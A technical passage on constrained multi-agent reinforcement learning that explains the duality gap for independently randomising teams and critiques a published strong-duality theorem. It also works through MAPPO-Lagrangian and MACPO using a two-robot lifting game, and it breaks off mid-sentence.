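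$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

As with the single controller, return and cost are linear in ν, since each is the sum over all (s, a) of ν(s, a) times the reward or cost, divided by 1 − γ. A valid measure must be non-negative, sum to one and balance the flow into and out of each state, and these conditions are also linear.

With one agent, the maximum of the priced objective at the best price equals the return of the best permitted policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this using the fact that the occupation measures of all policies form a convex and compact set. Convexity means that any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures is itself the occupation measure of some single policy. The priced objective is linear in the occupation measure ν for a fixed price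 and linear in the price for a fixed ν, and both variables range over convex sets. A minimax theorem therefore applies, so maximising over policies and minimising over prices give the same value in either order, which establishes the equality.

Agents who randomise separately must satisfy one more condition. For two agents it reads

$$\nu(s,a_1,a_2)\,\nu(s)=\nu(s,a_1)\,\nu(s,a_2)$$

where ν(s) is the total for the state and ν(s, a₁) adds up over the other agent's actions. The condition is quadratic, and it breaks the averaging argument. In the lifting game, with its single state, "both lift" satisfies it and so does "both wait". Their average is the shared coin, which puts 1/2 on both lifting. The left side is then 1/2, while the right side is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

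The quadratic condition also changes how hard the problem is to solve. With the full state visible, it can be solved in polynomial time for one agent with a budget or for a team without one. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for a team with a budget. They cite work suggesting that problems of this form are probably NP-complete, but this does not prove that the budgeted team problem itself is hard.

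Their argument also implies that the duality gap is the reward the team loses by randomising independently. At a fixed price, the team's best policy can be deterministic, and a deterministic joint policy is always a product of individual policies, so a team with a shared coin can't do better. The upper bound at the best price therefore equals the most a fully coordinated team could earn within budget. The gap is positive exactly when no optimal coordinated policy factorises into individual policies.

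Chen and colleagues construct an example with two agents, two safety constraints and a gap of 3/4. In its best product policy, each agent chooses its first action with probability 1/4. In general the gap cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), because they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

Better neural networks do not remove this loss. In the lifting game, each robot's policy is a single number, which any network can represent exactly, and the gap is still 0.414. Networks that can only approximate the desired policies introduce a separate error, and Paternain and colleagues show that its effect on the gap depends on how good the approximation is. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) extends the analysis to teams and shows that the joint approximation error is at most the sum of the agents' errors. For example, ten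 agents with an error of 0.01 each have a joint error of at most 0.1.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar 2023 result by Alatur and colleagues on constrained Markov potential games. In such a game, agents may have different rewards, but a single function, the potential, tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. A team with one shared reward is the special case in which the reward itself supplies the potential. Alatur and colleagues found that strong duality (a zero gap) can fail there too, so they looked for a Nash policy without relying on a price, using an algorithm in which agents improve one at a time.

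A Nash policy under a shared budget is one that no agent can improve by a permitted change of its own. Such a policy can earn much less than the best one. Suppose that in the lifting game robot 2 starts with q = 0.1 and robot 1 changes its policy first. Robot 1 raises p to 0.444, where the budget runs out. Robot 2 then can't lift more often without breaking the budget, so the team has reached a Nash policy. Its reward is 0.044, about half of what independent robots can earn. If q starts at zero, the team can get stuck at a reward of zero.

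### What the gap does to the guarantee

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier proofs for primal-dual methods in teams showed convergence only to a stationary point or, for DeCOM, covered one part of the policy while the other stayed fixed. A stationary point may be a poor policy, as the saddle in the lifting game shows. Chen and colleagues instead bound the reward and the constraint violation directly.

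They assume that some policy meets the constraint with a margin δ to spare. The algorithm solves the team problem almost exactly at each price, keeps the price below a cap λ_max, and after T rounds returns the policy of one round drawn at random. The expected reward falls short of the best product policy's by at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T. For a single budget, the bound on the violation has the form

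$$\lambda_{\max}\,\big(\text{average excess over budget}\big)_+\ \le\ \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}+2\Delta$$

where Δ is the duality gap, C does not depend on T, and the plus sign means that a negative excess counts as zero. With one agent Δ is zero and the right side vanishes in a long run. With a team, the term 2Δ remains however long the training.

The bound on the excess holds only if underspending in some rounds offsets overspending in others. In the lifting game the margin is 1/2, so the paper's formula gives a cap of about 5.66, and the bound tends to 0.83/5.66, or about 0.15. Half of the rounds exceed the budget by 0.5, so counting only those would give an average excess of 0.25, which is above the bound. With offsetting, the average excess is zero.

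The guarantee therefore applies to a team whose members all draw the same round, and that draw is itself a shared coin. It does not cover an operator who loads one fixed policy. The 2Δ term is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that a violation will occur. But in the example with gap 3/4, Chen and colleagues show that every individual policy the method generates breaks a constraint, even with exact calculations.

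### Learning without a price

Because the price on cost causes the problem, Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm that doesn't use one. In each round, it checks the constraints in random order. If it finds one that falls short by more than a set tolerance, all agents take a step that improves that constraint. If it finds none, they take a step that increases reward. To take a step, each agent estimates the expected return Q of each of its actions, assuming its teammates keep their current policies. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(αQ), where α is the step size, and rescales the results to sum to one.

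This works well on the lifting game. If the robots start at p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the cost is 0.46, which is within budget. Robot 2 raises its probability faster, because its partner lifts 40 per cent of the time and robot 1's partner lifts only 10 per cent of the time. Once the cost exceeds the budget, both robots lower their probabilities, and robot 1 lowers its faster because it is higher. Both kinds of step bring the two probabilities closer together. With exact values and small steps, they settle near 0.293 each, which is the best independent policy.

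The general guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. Its error includes an *advantage gap*, the largest difference between the advantage of a joint action and the sum of the agents' separate advantages:

$$\zeta=\sup_{s,a,\pi}\Big|A(s,a)-\sum_{m}A^{(m)}(s,a_m)\Big|$$

ζ is zero only when the joint Q function splits into a sum with one term per agent, as with robots that deliver separate parcels and never meet. Suppose that both robots in the lifting game currently wait. Lifting together has an advantage of 1, while lifting alone has an advantage of 0 for either robot, so ζ is at least 1. This is as large as the whole reward, so the guarantee is vacuous even though the algorithm succeeds.

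The bound is weaker for long horizons because it multiplies ζ by 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 this factor is 10,000, while the largest possible return is 100. Up to a constant, an advantage gap of 0.01 then allows an error as large as the largest possible return. The bound on the team's shortfall from the best return depends on the reward's advantage gap, and the bound on constraint violation depends on the largest gap among the constraints.

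Neither algorithm is better in every case. In the example where the primal-dual method breaks a constraint in every round, the price-free algorithm approaches the best product policy. With a step size of 0.001, for instance, both probabilities come within 0.014 of the optimum after about 51,000 steps. The theorem covers only favourable starts, in which the two probabilities are within a factor of 1.5 of each other and their product, which is 0.0625 at the optimum, lies between 0.06 and 0.135.

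In a second example, the primal-dual method finds the optimal policy in one round, but the price-free algorithm never meets the constraint if the two agents' starting probabilities add up to one. This includes the most common starting point, where each agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability. An engineer choosing between the methods therefore needs to know something about the game, and running the price-free algorithm from several starting points is a sensible precaution.

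### A theorem that claims the opposite

A 2023 theorem by Khan and Subramanian says that a team which randomises independently has no duality gap. It covers an infinite horizon with discounting, finitely many actions, countably many observations and bounded constraint costs, and an objective cost that is bounded from below. Their convention is to minimise a cost C(u) over team policies u while keeping a second cost D(u) within a threshold D̄. With L(u, λ) = C(u) + λ(D(u) − D̄), the central claim is

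$$\inf_{u}\sup_{\lambda\ge0}L(u,\lambda)=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\inf_{u}L(u,\lambda)$$

They add that an optimal policy exists, and that an optimal price also exists if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint.

The lifting game contradicts this when extended to an infinite horizon. Suppose the robots make their one decision at the first step, and the game then moves to an end state where every reward and cost is zero forever. Let C be minus the reward and D̄ be 1/2. There are finitely many states, observations and actions, all costs are bounded, and waiting meets the constraint with 1/2 to spare, so every assumption holds. The first step is not discounted and later steps contribute nothing, so the left side is −0.086 and the right side is −0.5 for any discount factor.

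Khan and Subramanian let agents act on their histories, but this does not make the theorem hold here. In a longer game, the agents could use a random event that they had all seen as a shared coin flip. In this game, the only decision that matters comes before any history exists.

The error lies in how the proof mixes policies. It lets each agent draw a policy at random, independently of the others, before the game starts, and considers the set of all such independent draws. It then applies a minimax theorem that needs a convex set and an objective that is convex on it. Two ways of averaging are available, and neither satisfies both conditions:

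- Averaging whole team draws makes the objective linear, which is what the proof uses. But the average of "both surely lift" and "both surely wait" is the shared coin, which is not an independent draw, so the set isn't convex.
- Averaging each agent's draw separately keeps the set convex. The same two plans then average to two robots that each lift with probability 1/2. At λ = 1 both plans have a priced cost of −1/2 and their average has a priced cost of 0, so the objective isn't convex.

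The argument works for a larger set, in which the whole team draws its policies jointly. The proof notes that this set is convex and compact, and it already includes the necessary continuity argument. So the theorem appears to be right for teams that share a random draw before the game, but wrong for the teams it describes. Primal-dual training, which Khan and Subramanian build on the theorem, therefore loses its theoretical support for independent agents. Their error bounds for compressing an agent's history are less affected, because they hold at a fixed price on cost.

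The same step appears in Khan and Subramanian's earlier version, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, published in March 2023, four months before the longer paper. The abstract of their conference paper, *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, makes the same claim. Chen and colleagues cite none of these three papers, although fully observed teams like theirs are a special case of Khan and Subramanian's model. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), a paper on mixtures of team policies, cites both Chen and colleagues and Khan and Subramanian, along with an older counterexample by Borkar about common randomness in distributed control.

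### Shared seeds and timed schedules

Independent robots have no way to switch plans together. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues studied a planning model for teams with bounded expected resource use and observed that randomised policies cause miscoordination. The simplest remedy is a shared random seed. Before a shift, the operator gives every robot the same seed, so their random number generators all produce the same sequence of coin tosses. The robots then don't need to communicate while they work.

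In a finite game, a shared seed eliminates the gap, even with partial views. At any fixed price the team has a deterministic best plan, so the bound on return at the best price is no higher than the return of the best mixture of deterministic plans within budget. A team with a shared seed can play that mixture, and with a single budget it never has to mix more than two plans. The seed only selects the plan, and each robot still acts on what it sees.

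The plan works only if the robots stay synchronised. If one restarts and loses its place in the sequence, each robot still lifts in half of all rounds, but no longer in the same half. The reward drops to 0.25 and the cost rises to 0.75, well over budget. Robots that lift independently with probability 0.293 get a much lower reward but cannot fail in this way.

If the budget covers several rounds, the robots can use a clock instead of the seed. Suppose they play the lifting game twice and may close the aisle once in total. They can lift together in the first round and wait in the second, for a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The coin gives the same reward and cost on average, but the schedule keeps to the budget in every run. If each robot instead lifted independently with probability 0.293 in each round, the expected total reward would be 0.17.

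With an odd number of rounds, the schedule leaves part of the budget unused. Over three rounds the budget is 1.5, so the robots can lift together once, with 0.5 left over. If they act on the round number alone, the best use of the remainder is one round of independent lifting. This gives a total of 1.086, compared with the bound of 1.5 from the best price. The total gap is still 0.414, but it doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so over eleven rounds it is less than 0.04 per round.

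Discounting lets the robots use the budget exactly if the game repeats forever with γ of at least 1/2 and the budget is half of the largest possible discounted cost. They do this by lifting together whenever the remaining budget covers the cost of a lift, and the gap is zero. At γ = 0.99 they lift in each of the first 68 rounds and only occasionally after that, so an operator who wants the closures spread evenly would need a different constraint.

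A schedule also requires policies that depend on the time step. The product policies of Chen and colleagues depend only on the current state, so they can follow a schedule only if the state includes a clock. A recurrent policy can track the time step in its memory.

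## MAPPO-Lagrangian: central critics for reward and cost, and one price

A price on cost can miss the best independent policy, but it is easy to add to an existing training program. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds one to MAPPO, the version of PPO for teams. A second central critic learns to predict cost, and every robot trains on the reward minus the price times the cost. Gu and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 with separate costs, limits and prices for each agent. The version below uses one team cost and one price, to match the constrained cooperative Markov game.

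PPO-Lagrangian, the single-agent counterpart of MAPPO-Lagrangian, is a common baseline in safe reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task suites Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium made it popular. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also provided tasks for teams and a library of 16 algorithms.

### The gradient for one robot

Let τ stand for everything that happens in one episode, and let θᵢ be the parameters of robot i's actor. The probability of τ is a product of the start, the observations, the robots' choices and the transitions:

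$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t\Omega(o_t\mid s_t)\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t};\theta_i)\Big]P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The gradient of the expected return is the expected value of the episode's return times the gradient of log p(τ). The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and θᵢ appears only in the terms for robot i's own actions. The cameras, the floor and the teammates' policies all drop out. Rewards from before step t also drop out on average, because the action at step t cannot affect them. What remains is

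$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J_R=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,Q_R(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\Big]$$

where Q_R(h, a) is the expected future reward given the joint history and the joint action. The gradient of J_C is the same with a cost value Q_C in place of Q_R.

In this formula, the central critic's output Q multiplies the actor's gradient, which itself uses only local history. Central information can therefore change how much an update raises or lowers an action's probability, but the robot never needs that information to act.

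Subtracting the average value V_R(h) from Q_R(h, a) does not change the expected gradient, because V_R doesn't depend on the action, and it usually reduces the noise. The result is the advantage A_R, and the same subtraction for cost gives A_C. For the priced objective J_R − λ(J_C − d), the two gradients combine into

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(A_R-\lambda A_C)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\Big]$$

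The budget d is a constant, so it has no gradient. It affects the actors only through the price.

### One round of training

A round of the algorithm has seven steps:

1. Run the current actors for a batch of episodes. Store every robot's history and action, the states, and the team's rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost per episode to get the measured cost Ĵ_C.
3. Fit one critic to the rewards that followed each step and another to the costs. For a budget per shift, the cost critic uses no discount.
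4. Compute both advantages from the critics' prediction errors. Gu and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation, which adds the errors of later steps with shrinking weights.
5. Combine the results into A = A_R − λA_C.
6. Update every actor with PPO's clipped objective, using A and that robot's own probability ratio.
7. Set λ to max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d)) and start again.

Suppose a robot entered a junction, and the critics estimate that this led to 0.6 more deliveries and 0.5 more collisions than average. At λ = 1, the combined advantage is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the update makes entering more likely.

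If the batch averaged four collisions per shift against a budget of two, a step size of 0.5 raises λ from 1 to 2. The same two advantages then combine to 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the update makes entering less likely. The combined advantage changes sign at λ = 1.2, where the gain from the extra deliveries equals the penalty for the extra collisions.

Gu and colleagues set λ differently. They reset it to zero for each agent in each round, then raise it over a few passes through the batch (five in their experiments). Their pseudocode computes the combined advantage before these passes, while λ is still zero, so a program must recompute the advantage in every pass for λ to have any effect. Resetting λ prevents old violations from building up in it, but also leaves few steps for it to become high enough. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five passes may be too few early in training.

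They also estimate the violation by averaging the cost critic's values over all steps, whereas step 7 uses the measured total. As in Diddigi and colleagues' update, this can leave the price too low. With a steady cost, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the estimate is only about 10 per cent too low. But with a budget per shift, a fleet that has 3.9 collisions per shift, at a steady rate, would appear to have 1.95 and so to meet a budget of two. Measured totals avoid this error, provided they come from the environment the budget applies to. Shmueli and Shperberg, for instance, set the price from real episodes, although their actors learn in a simulator.

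### Why there are two critics

A single critic could learn the combined value, reward minus λ times cost, but its target would change whenever λ did. For a state with 40 deliveries and three collisions to come, the combined value is 37 at λ = 1 and 34 at λ = 2. Until the critic catches up, a collision in the current step is weighted by the new λ, while predicted collisions are still weighted by the old one. After λ rises, actions that lead to later collisions are therefore penalised too little. Diddigi and colleagues used a combined critic, which works only if λ changes slowly. With separate critics for reward and cost, a change in λ requires retraining only to follow the resulting change in the policies.

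Keeping them separate creates a different trap. PPO programs commonly standardise advantages, which means subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation, σ. If a program standardises A_R and A_C separately before combining them, the actors respond to an effective price of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}$$

Suppose σ_R is 2 deliveries, σ_C is 0.25 collisions and both means are zero. At λ = 1, the effective price is 8 deliveries per collision. The junction entry above would score 0.6/2 − 0.5/0.25 = −1.7, so the update would lower the probability of an action that it raised before. If the robots later learn to avoid most collisions and σ_C falls to 0.05, the effective price rises to 40 with no change in λ.

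Standardising after combining the two parts avoids this, because both are divided by the same number. Some rescaling is still useful, since the right step size for λ otherwise depends on whether reward counts parcels or tonnes. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced a method that makes tuning independent of the numerical scales of reward and cost. Under any such scheme, λ should not be read directly as deliveries per collision or compared between programs that scale differently.

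### What the critics receive as input

During training, the critics can receive the state, the joint history of all robots, or both. The state is compact and exact, but a critic that receives only the state can give the wrong gradient when agents see only part of it, as Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives their results for perfectly learned critics.

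| Critic's input | Expected gradient | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's history | Correct | Lowest |
| Joint history | Correct | At least as high as with one agent's history |
| State | Can be wrong | If the gradient is correct, at least as high as with joint history |
| Joint history and state | Correct | At least as high as with joint history |

These proofs concern reward, but they hold equally for cost, because replacing r with c changes nothing in the argument.

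As an example of how this noise arises, suppose robot 1 is waiting at the entrance to an aisle it cannot see into. When its camera shows this view, the aisle is occupied one time in five. Entering instead of waiting saves time worth 0.3 deliveries, but causes one collision if the aisle is occupied. A cost critic that also receives the state predicts one collision from entering if the aisle is occupied and none if it is empty. The actor receives the same input in both cases, so it can learn only the average risk of 0.2 collisions.

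At λ = 1, entering beats waiting by 0.1 on average, but the difference in a single update ranges from +0.3 for an empty aisle to −0.7 for an occupied one. At λ = 2, waiting is better by 0.1 on average, so the robot learns to stay out of every such aisle, including the four in five that are empty. A robot that could see inside would enter the empty ones at any λ. The critic's input shows whether the aisle is occupied throughout training, but the actor's input doesn't, so no update can teach the actor to tell empty aisles from occupied ones.

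In this example, a critic that receives only the state adds noise but no error, but it does introduce error when the robot can gather information. Suppose the robot can spend one step looking into the aisle before it decides. Looking moves nothing, so the state doesn't change. A state-only critic therefore predicts the same future cost before and after the look, and a one-step advantage gives looking no credit for the collisions it prevents. A critic with the history can distinguish a robot that has looked from one that hasn't.

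Lyu and colleagues calculate a case of this in Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem. Two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Listening costs 2 and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Under a policy that listens twice and then opens the more promising door, the state-only value of listening is −18.175 wherever the tiger is. After both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, however, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9. (The paper gives 19.93, which omits the cost of the extra listening.)

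The size of this error depends on how a program computes the advantage. If it adds up the actual costs to the end of the episode and subtracts the critic's prediction only as a baseline, the expected gradient is correct even with a state-only critic, because a robot's action depends on the state only through the robot's history. Generalised advantage estimation lies between this full-episode sum and the one-step estimate, so it reduces the error but does not remove it.

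A central critic also doesn't make separate actors coordinate better. Lyu and colleagues prove that the joint-history critic gives the same expected gradient as a critic with one agent's history. They demonstrate this in the Climb Game, where two agents earn 11 if both choose their first action but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. Against a partner that initially plays at random, the first action earns either agent −6.3 on average, while the third earns 3.7 for one and 1.7 for the other. Over 50 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled on the third action, which earns 5. The central critic can represent the reward of 11, but each actor's update averages over its partner's current behaviour.

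In their larger experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method, the critics often performed about equally. The exceptions went in several directions:

- In Dec-Tiger, agents with a joint-history critic stopped listening and simply opened an agreed door. Agents with local critics did better.
- In a pursuit task, enlarging the grid from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 hurt the joint-history critic more than local critics.
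- In most StarCraft scenarios, state-only critics did best. Distant units rarely matter there, so agents lose little by acting on what they currently see.
- In a box-pushing task, the state-only critic's error seems to have helped. Its agents reached a target worth 100, while agents with a local or joint-history critic settled for one worth 10.
- In a predator-prey task, a critic with both history and state had a clear advantage.

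Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both history and state by default. This adds noise, but the critic is easier to learn than one given history alone. Amato, a co-author, notes that variants of MAPPO support this choice.

History does not correct every critic error, however. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, solved a single-agent control problem exactly. The best policy the agent could represent had a control cost only 10.4 per cent higher than ideal control with full observation, but bias in the critic left standard actor-critic learning far from that policy. In deep-learning experiments, changing how far ahead the agent looked helped, but adding memory did not.

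Neither set of experiments has a cost budget. With a budget, the measured cost gives some protection against errors in the cost critic. If the critic underestimates risk, collisions still add to the measured cost, which raises the Lagrange multiplier. A higher multiplier corrects the average cost, but it can't fix a critic that attributes the cost to the wrong actions.

### A price that lags and overshoots

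Convergence proofs require the price to change slowly. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes such a proof for a related method with a price for each state. In that proof, the updates converge to a locally optimal policy if the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the price slowest, with step sizes that shrink over time. Until the price has risen enough, the team can remain over budget.

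The lag can be very long in a team. In the lifting game, the gradient of the priced objective for robot 1 is q − λ(1 − q), where q is robot 2's probability of lifting. If both robots lift 99 per cent of the time, robot 1 has no reason to lift less until λ exceeds 99, because robot 2 would almost always close the aisle anyway. With a step size of 0.3, λ takes about 660 rounds to reach that value. Both robots then stop lifting. If exploration keeps their probabilities at 0.01 or more, neither starts again until λ falls to about 0.01, roughly 690 rounds later. The faster alternation described earlier depends on the team finding its best joint plan at each price, which separate gradient steps don't do.

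Stooke and colleagues treat the price as a control problem. In control terms, the usual update is *integral* control, since λ is proportional to the sum of all past errors. They add a *proportional* term for the current error and a *derivative* term for its change. With eₖ for the measured cost minus the budget in round k, the simplest form of this PID rule is

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\Big)$$

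Suppose the fleet has four collisions per shift for three rounds and then 2.5, with a budget of two. With K_I = 0.5 alone, λ is 1, 2, 3 and then 3.25, so it is still rising when collisions fall. Adding K_P = 0.5 gives 2, 3, 4 and then 3.5, so λ responds sooner and falls as soon as the fleet improves. Stooke and colleagues reported better performance than earlier methods on Safety Gym, whose tasks have one robot.

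A strong proportional term can stabilise the best independent policy in the lifting game, whereas the plain update drifts away from it. No fixed price can do this because of the duality gap, but here the price responds to the current cost. With exact gradients and small steps, any K_P above √2 is enough near the solution. Farther away, the outcome depends on where training starts. At K_P = 5 with a small K_I, robots that start with lifting probabilities of 0.1 exceed the budget for a while and then settle at 0.293, but robots that start at 0.9 still move towards lifting every time.

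The drawback is having to choose three coefficients. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a test of the derivative gain on CarPush, a simulated driving task. Raising the gain from 0.001 to 1 reduced the violation rate from 99.8 to 50.6 per cent and the average cost from 121 to 35. On a second task, CarButton, none of the three gains tested brought the violation rate below 99.8 per cent.

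Tuning is harder with several constraints. In experiments of this kind, *LOCU* (2026) reports that the PID rule followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001. It also describes the plain update as sensitive to the Lagrange multiplier's starting value and to the relative step sizes of the policy and the multiplier. Both papers propose rival methods, so independent tests would carry more weight, but both sets of results indicate that PID moves part of the tuning problem into its coefficients.

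### Overly cautious policies

If the Lagrange multiplier rises too high, the robots hardly move. Gu and colleagues note that earlier single-agent Lagrangian methods did well on safety but earned poor rewards. Accumulated error is one possible cause. If the fleet starts training two collisions over budget and stays there for 50 rounds, the errors sum to 100. If it then runs one collision under budget, it needs another 100 rounds to bring the sum back to zero.

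*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes this build-up when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a weighted average of past errors in which early rounds gradually lose their influence. But when the team is exactly at budget, the error is zero, so the average and the price both decay to zero. If the task needs a positive price, the team can sustain one only by staying somewhat over budget.

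Other remedies keep the sum. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an immediate response to the current violation, much like the proportional term, and calls oscillation a widely recognised problem even with a single price. A high price also enlarges the actor's update, so the PID method divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as *CSPO* (2026) explains. In the junction example at λ = 2, this changes the combined advantage from −0.4 to −0.13. The sign stays the same, so the rescaling doesn't change which actions the price favours.

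### One signal for six robots

In the team version, all actors receive the same combined advantage at each step. Suppose robots 1 and 2 collide just as robot 5 delivers a parcel in a far corner. If A_R is 0.8, A_C is 0.9 and λ is 2, the combined advantage is 0.8 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.0, so the update discourages robot 5's delivery along with the two moves that caused the crash.

Over many shifts this cancels out if robot 5's choices don't affect collisions elsewhere, but it adds to the noise that a shared reward already causes. The added noise grows in proportion to λ, so learning is noisiest when the team is far over budget and λ is large. Better control of λ does not address this. Zheng and colleagues divide the shared cost among the agents so that each receives a signal closer to its own contribution.

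Updating all actors at once can also change the joint policy too much, because PPO clips each robot's probability ratio separately. If ε is 0.2 and all six robots raise the probability of their chosen actions by 20 per cent, the joint action becomes about three times as likely (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). Each update also relies on advantages computed for the teammates' old policies, so two robots can both learn to enter a junction that was safe for either one alone. Gu and colleagues therefore update agents one after another in random order, and adjust each agent's reward advantage for the policy changes of the agents updated before it.

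## MACPO: limiting the cost of each agent's update in turn

MAPPO-Lagrangian increases its penalty on cost only after the team has exceeded the cost limit. Gu and colleagues proposed it alongside Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), which estimates how much an update will add to the cost before making it. The agents update their policies one after another, and each chooses only among changes that keep the estimated cost within the limit.

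MACPO extends constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a single-agent method that Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They compared CPO with a primal-dual method that took the same kind of small policy steps. On the Ant-Circle task, the primal-dual agent roughly kept to its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. By then the Lagrange multiplier, which weights the penalty on cost, had fallen, and it could not rise fast enough to match the new behaviour.

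### How far one agent can move

A program that has run only the current policy can't measure the cost of a new one, but it can estimate that cost if the two policies are similar. The usual measure of similarity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}$$

It is zero when the old policy π and the new policy π̄ agree. Moving a choice between two actions from 50:50 to 60:40 gives a divergence of about 0.02. With D_max for the largest divergence in any state, the new policy's cost satisfies

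$$J_C(\bar\pi)\le J_C(\pi)+L_C(\bar\pi)+K\,D_{\max}(\pi,\bar\pi),\qquad K=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The *surrogate cost* L_C adds up the old policy's cost advantages over the states the old policy visits, weighting the actions by the new policy's probabilities, so the program can compute it from existing data. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states. A matching lower bound holds for reward. The *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the old one for these estimates to be useful.

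The last term is extremely conservative. If γ is 0.99 and the largest cost advantage is 1, K is 39,600. If a policy's cost is 5 below its limit and the update leaves the surrogate cost unchanged, D_max can be at most 0.000126, so a 50:50 choice between two actions can shift only to about 50.8:49.2.

CPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the average divergence. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023) states the resulting problem as maximising the surrogate reward, subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ and an expected discounted cost within the limit.

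### Splitting a joint advantage

In a team, the advantage of a joint action depends on what everyone does. Gu and colleagues split it with the *multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma*, which they take from earlier work by Kuba and colleagues on teams without constraints. Put the agents in any order, and let Q with the superscript 1:h be the expected return when the first h agents take given actions and the rest follow their current policies. Then

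$$A(s,a)=\sum_{h=1}^{n}\Big[Q^{1:h}(s,a_{1:h})-Q^{1:h-1}(s,a_{1:h-1})\Big]$$

where the first term subtracts V(s), because no action has been fixed yet. For two agents this is

$$A(s,a_1,a_2)=\big[Q^{1}(s,a_1)-V(s)\big]+\big[Q(s,a_1,a_2)-Q^{1}(s,a_1)\big]$$

The two copies of Q¹ cancel, which proves the lemma for two agents, and longer sums cancel in the same way.

In the lifting game, suppose each robot lifts half the time, so the average reward is 0.25. If robot 1 lifts, the expected reward rises to 0.5, an advantage of 0.25. If robot 2 then also lifts, the reward rises to 1, a further advantage of 0.5. The total, 0.75, equals the advantage of lifting together. Adding the robots' separate advantages, each measured against a partner that still lifts half the time, would give only 0.5. The lemma is exact for every reward function because each agent's term is conditioned on the earlier agents'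 actions.

### Taking turns

MACPO uses the lemma to let each agent respond to its teammates' latest changes. Suppose the team's reward is 1 if exactly one of two robots enters a junction, −5 if both do and 0 if neither does. If robot 1 enters with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − 7p higher when robot 2 enters than when it waits. At p = 0.10 the difference is +0.3, so two robots that both start at 0.10 and update at the same time will both enter more often. If robot 1 first moves to 0.20, the difference becomes −0.4, and robot 2 enters less often.

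The program can reuse the same batch for robot 2's turn instead of running the robots again. It multiplies each stored advantage by robot 1's new probability for the recorded action divided by its old one. Steps in which robot 1 entered now count double (0.20/0.10), and steps in which it waited count 0.89 times as much (0.80/0.90). Robot 2 then updates as if the batch had come from robot 1's new policy.

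In the theoretical version, the algorithm starts each round by computing all advantages exactly and drawing a random order of agents. In that order, each agent maximises its surrogate reward minus a KL penalty, subject to limits on its own cost and on how far its policy diverges from the old one. The divergence limit stops the update from pushing teammates over their cost limits. Keeping the old policy gives this objective a value of zero, so its maximum is at least zero. The agents' maxima sum to a lower bound on the team's improvement in reward, so the reward can't fall.

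A reward that never falls can still stay at zero, as it does in the lifting game if both robots start by always waiting. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues proved that a related method explores safely and converges to a Nash policy in finite-horizon games small enough to list every state. Their method solves a constrained decision problem for each agent and follows the steepest improvement, but it can get stuck in the same way.

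### The guarantee and an error in its proof

Gu and colleagues state that every policy in the sequence keeps every agent's expected cost within its limit while the reward never falls. The proof assumes exact advantages, exact maximisation, policies that take the full state as input and a first policy that already meets every constraint. Their pseudocode allows unsafe initial policies, but the proof doesn't cover them. If an agent starts over its limit, the conditions can rule out every policy, including the current one.

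The safety half also has a more basic problem. For agent i's cost, the paper gives the bound

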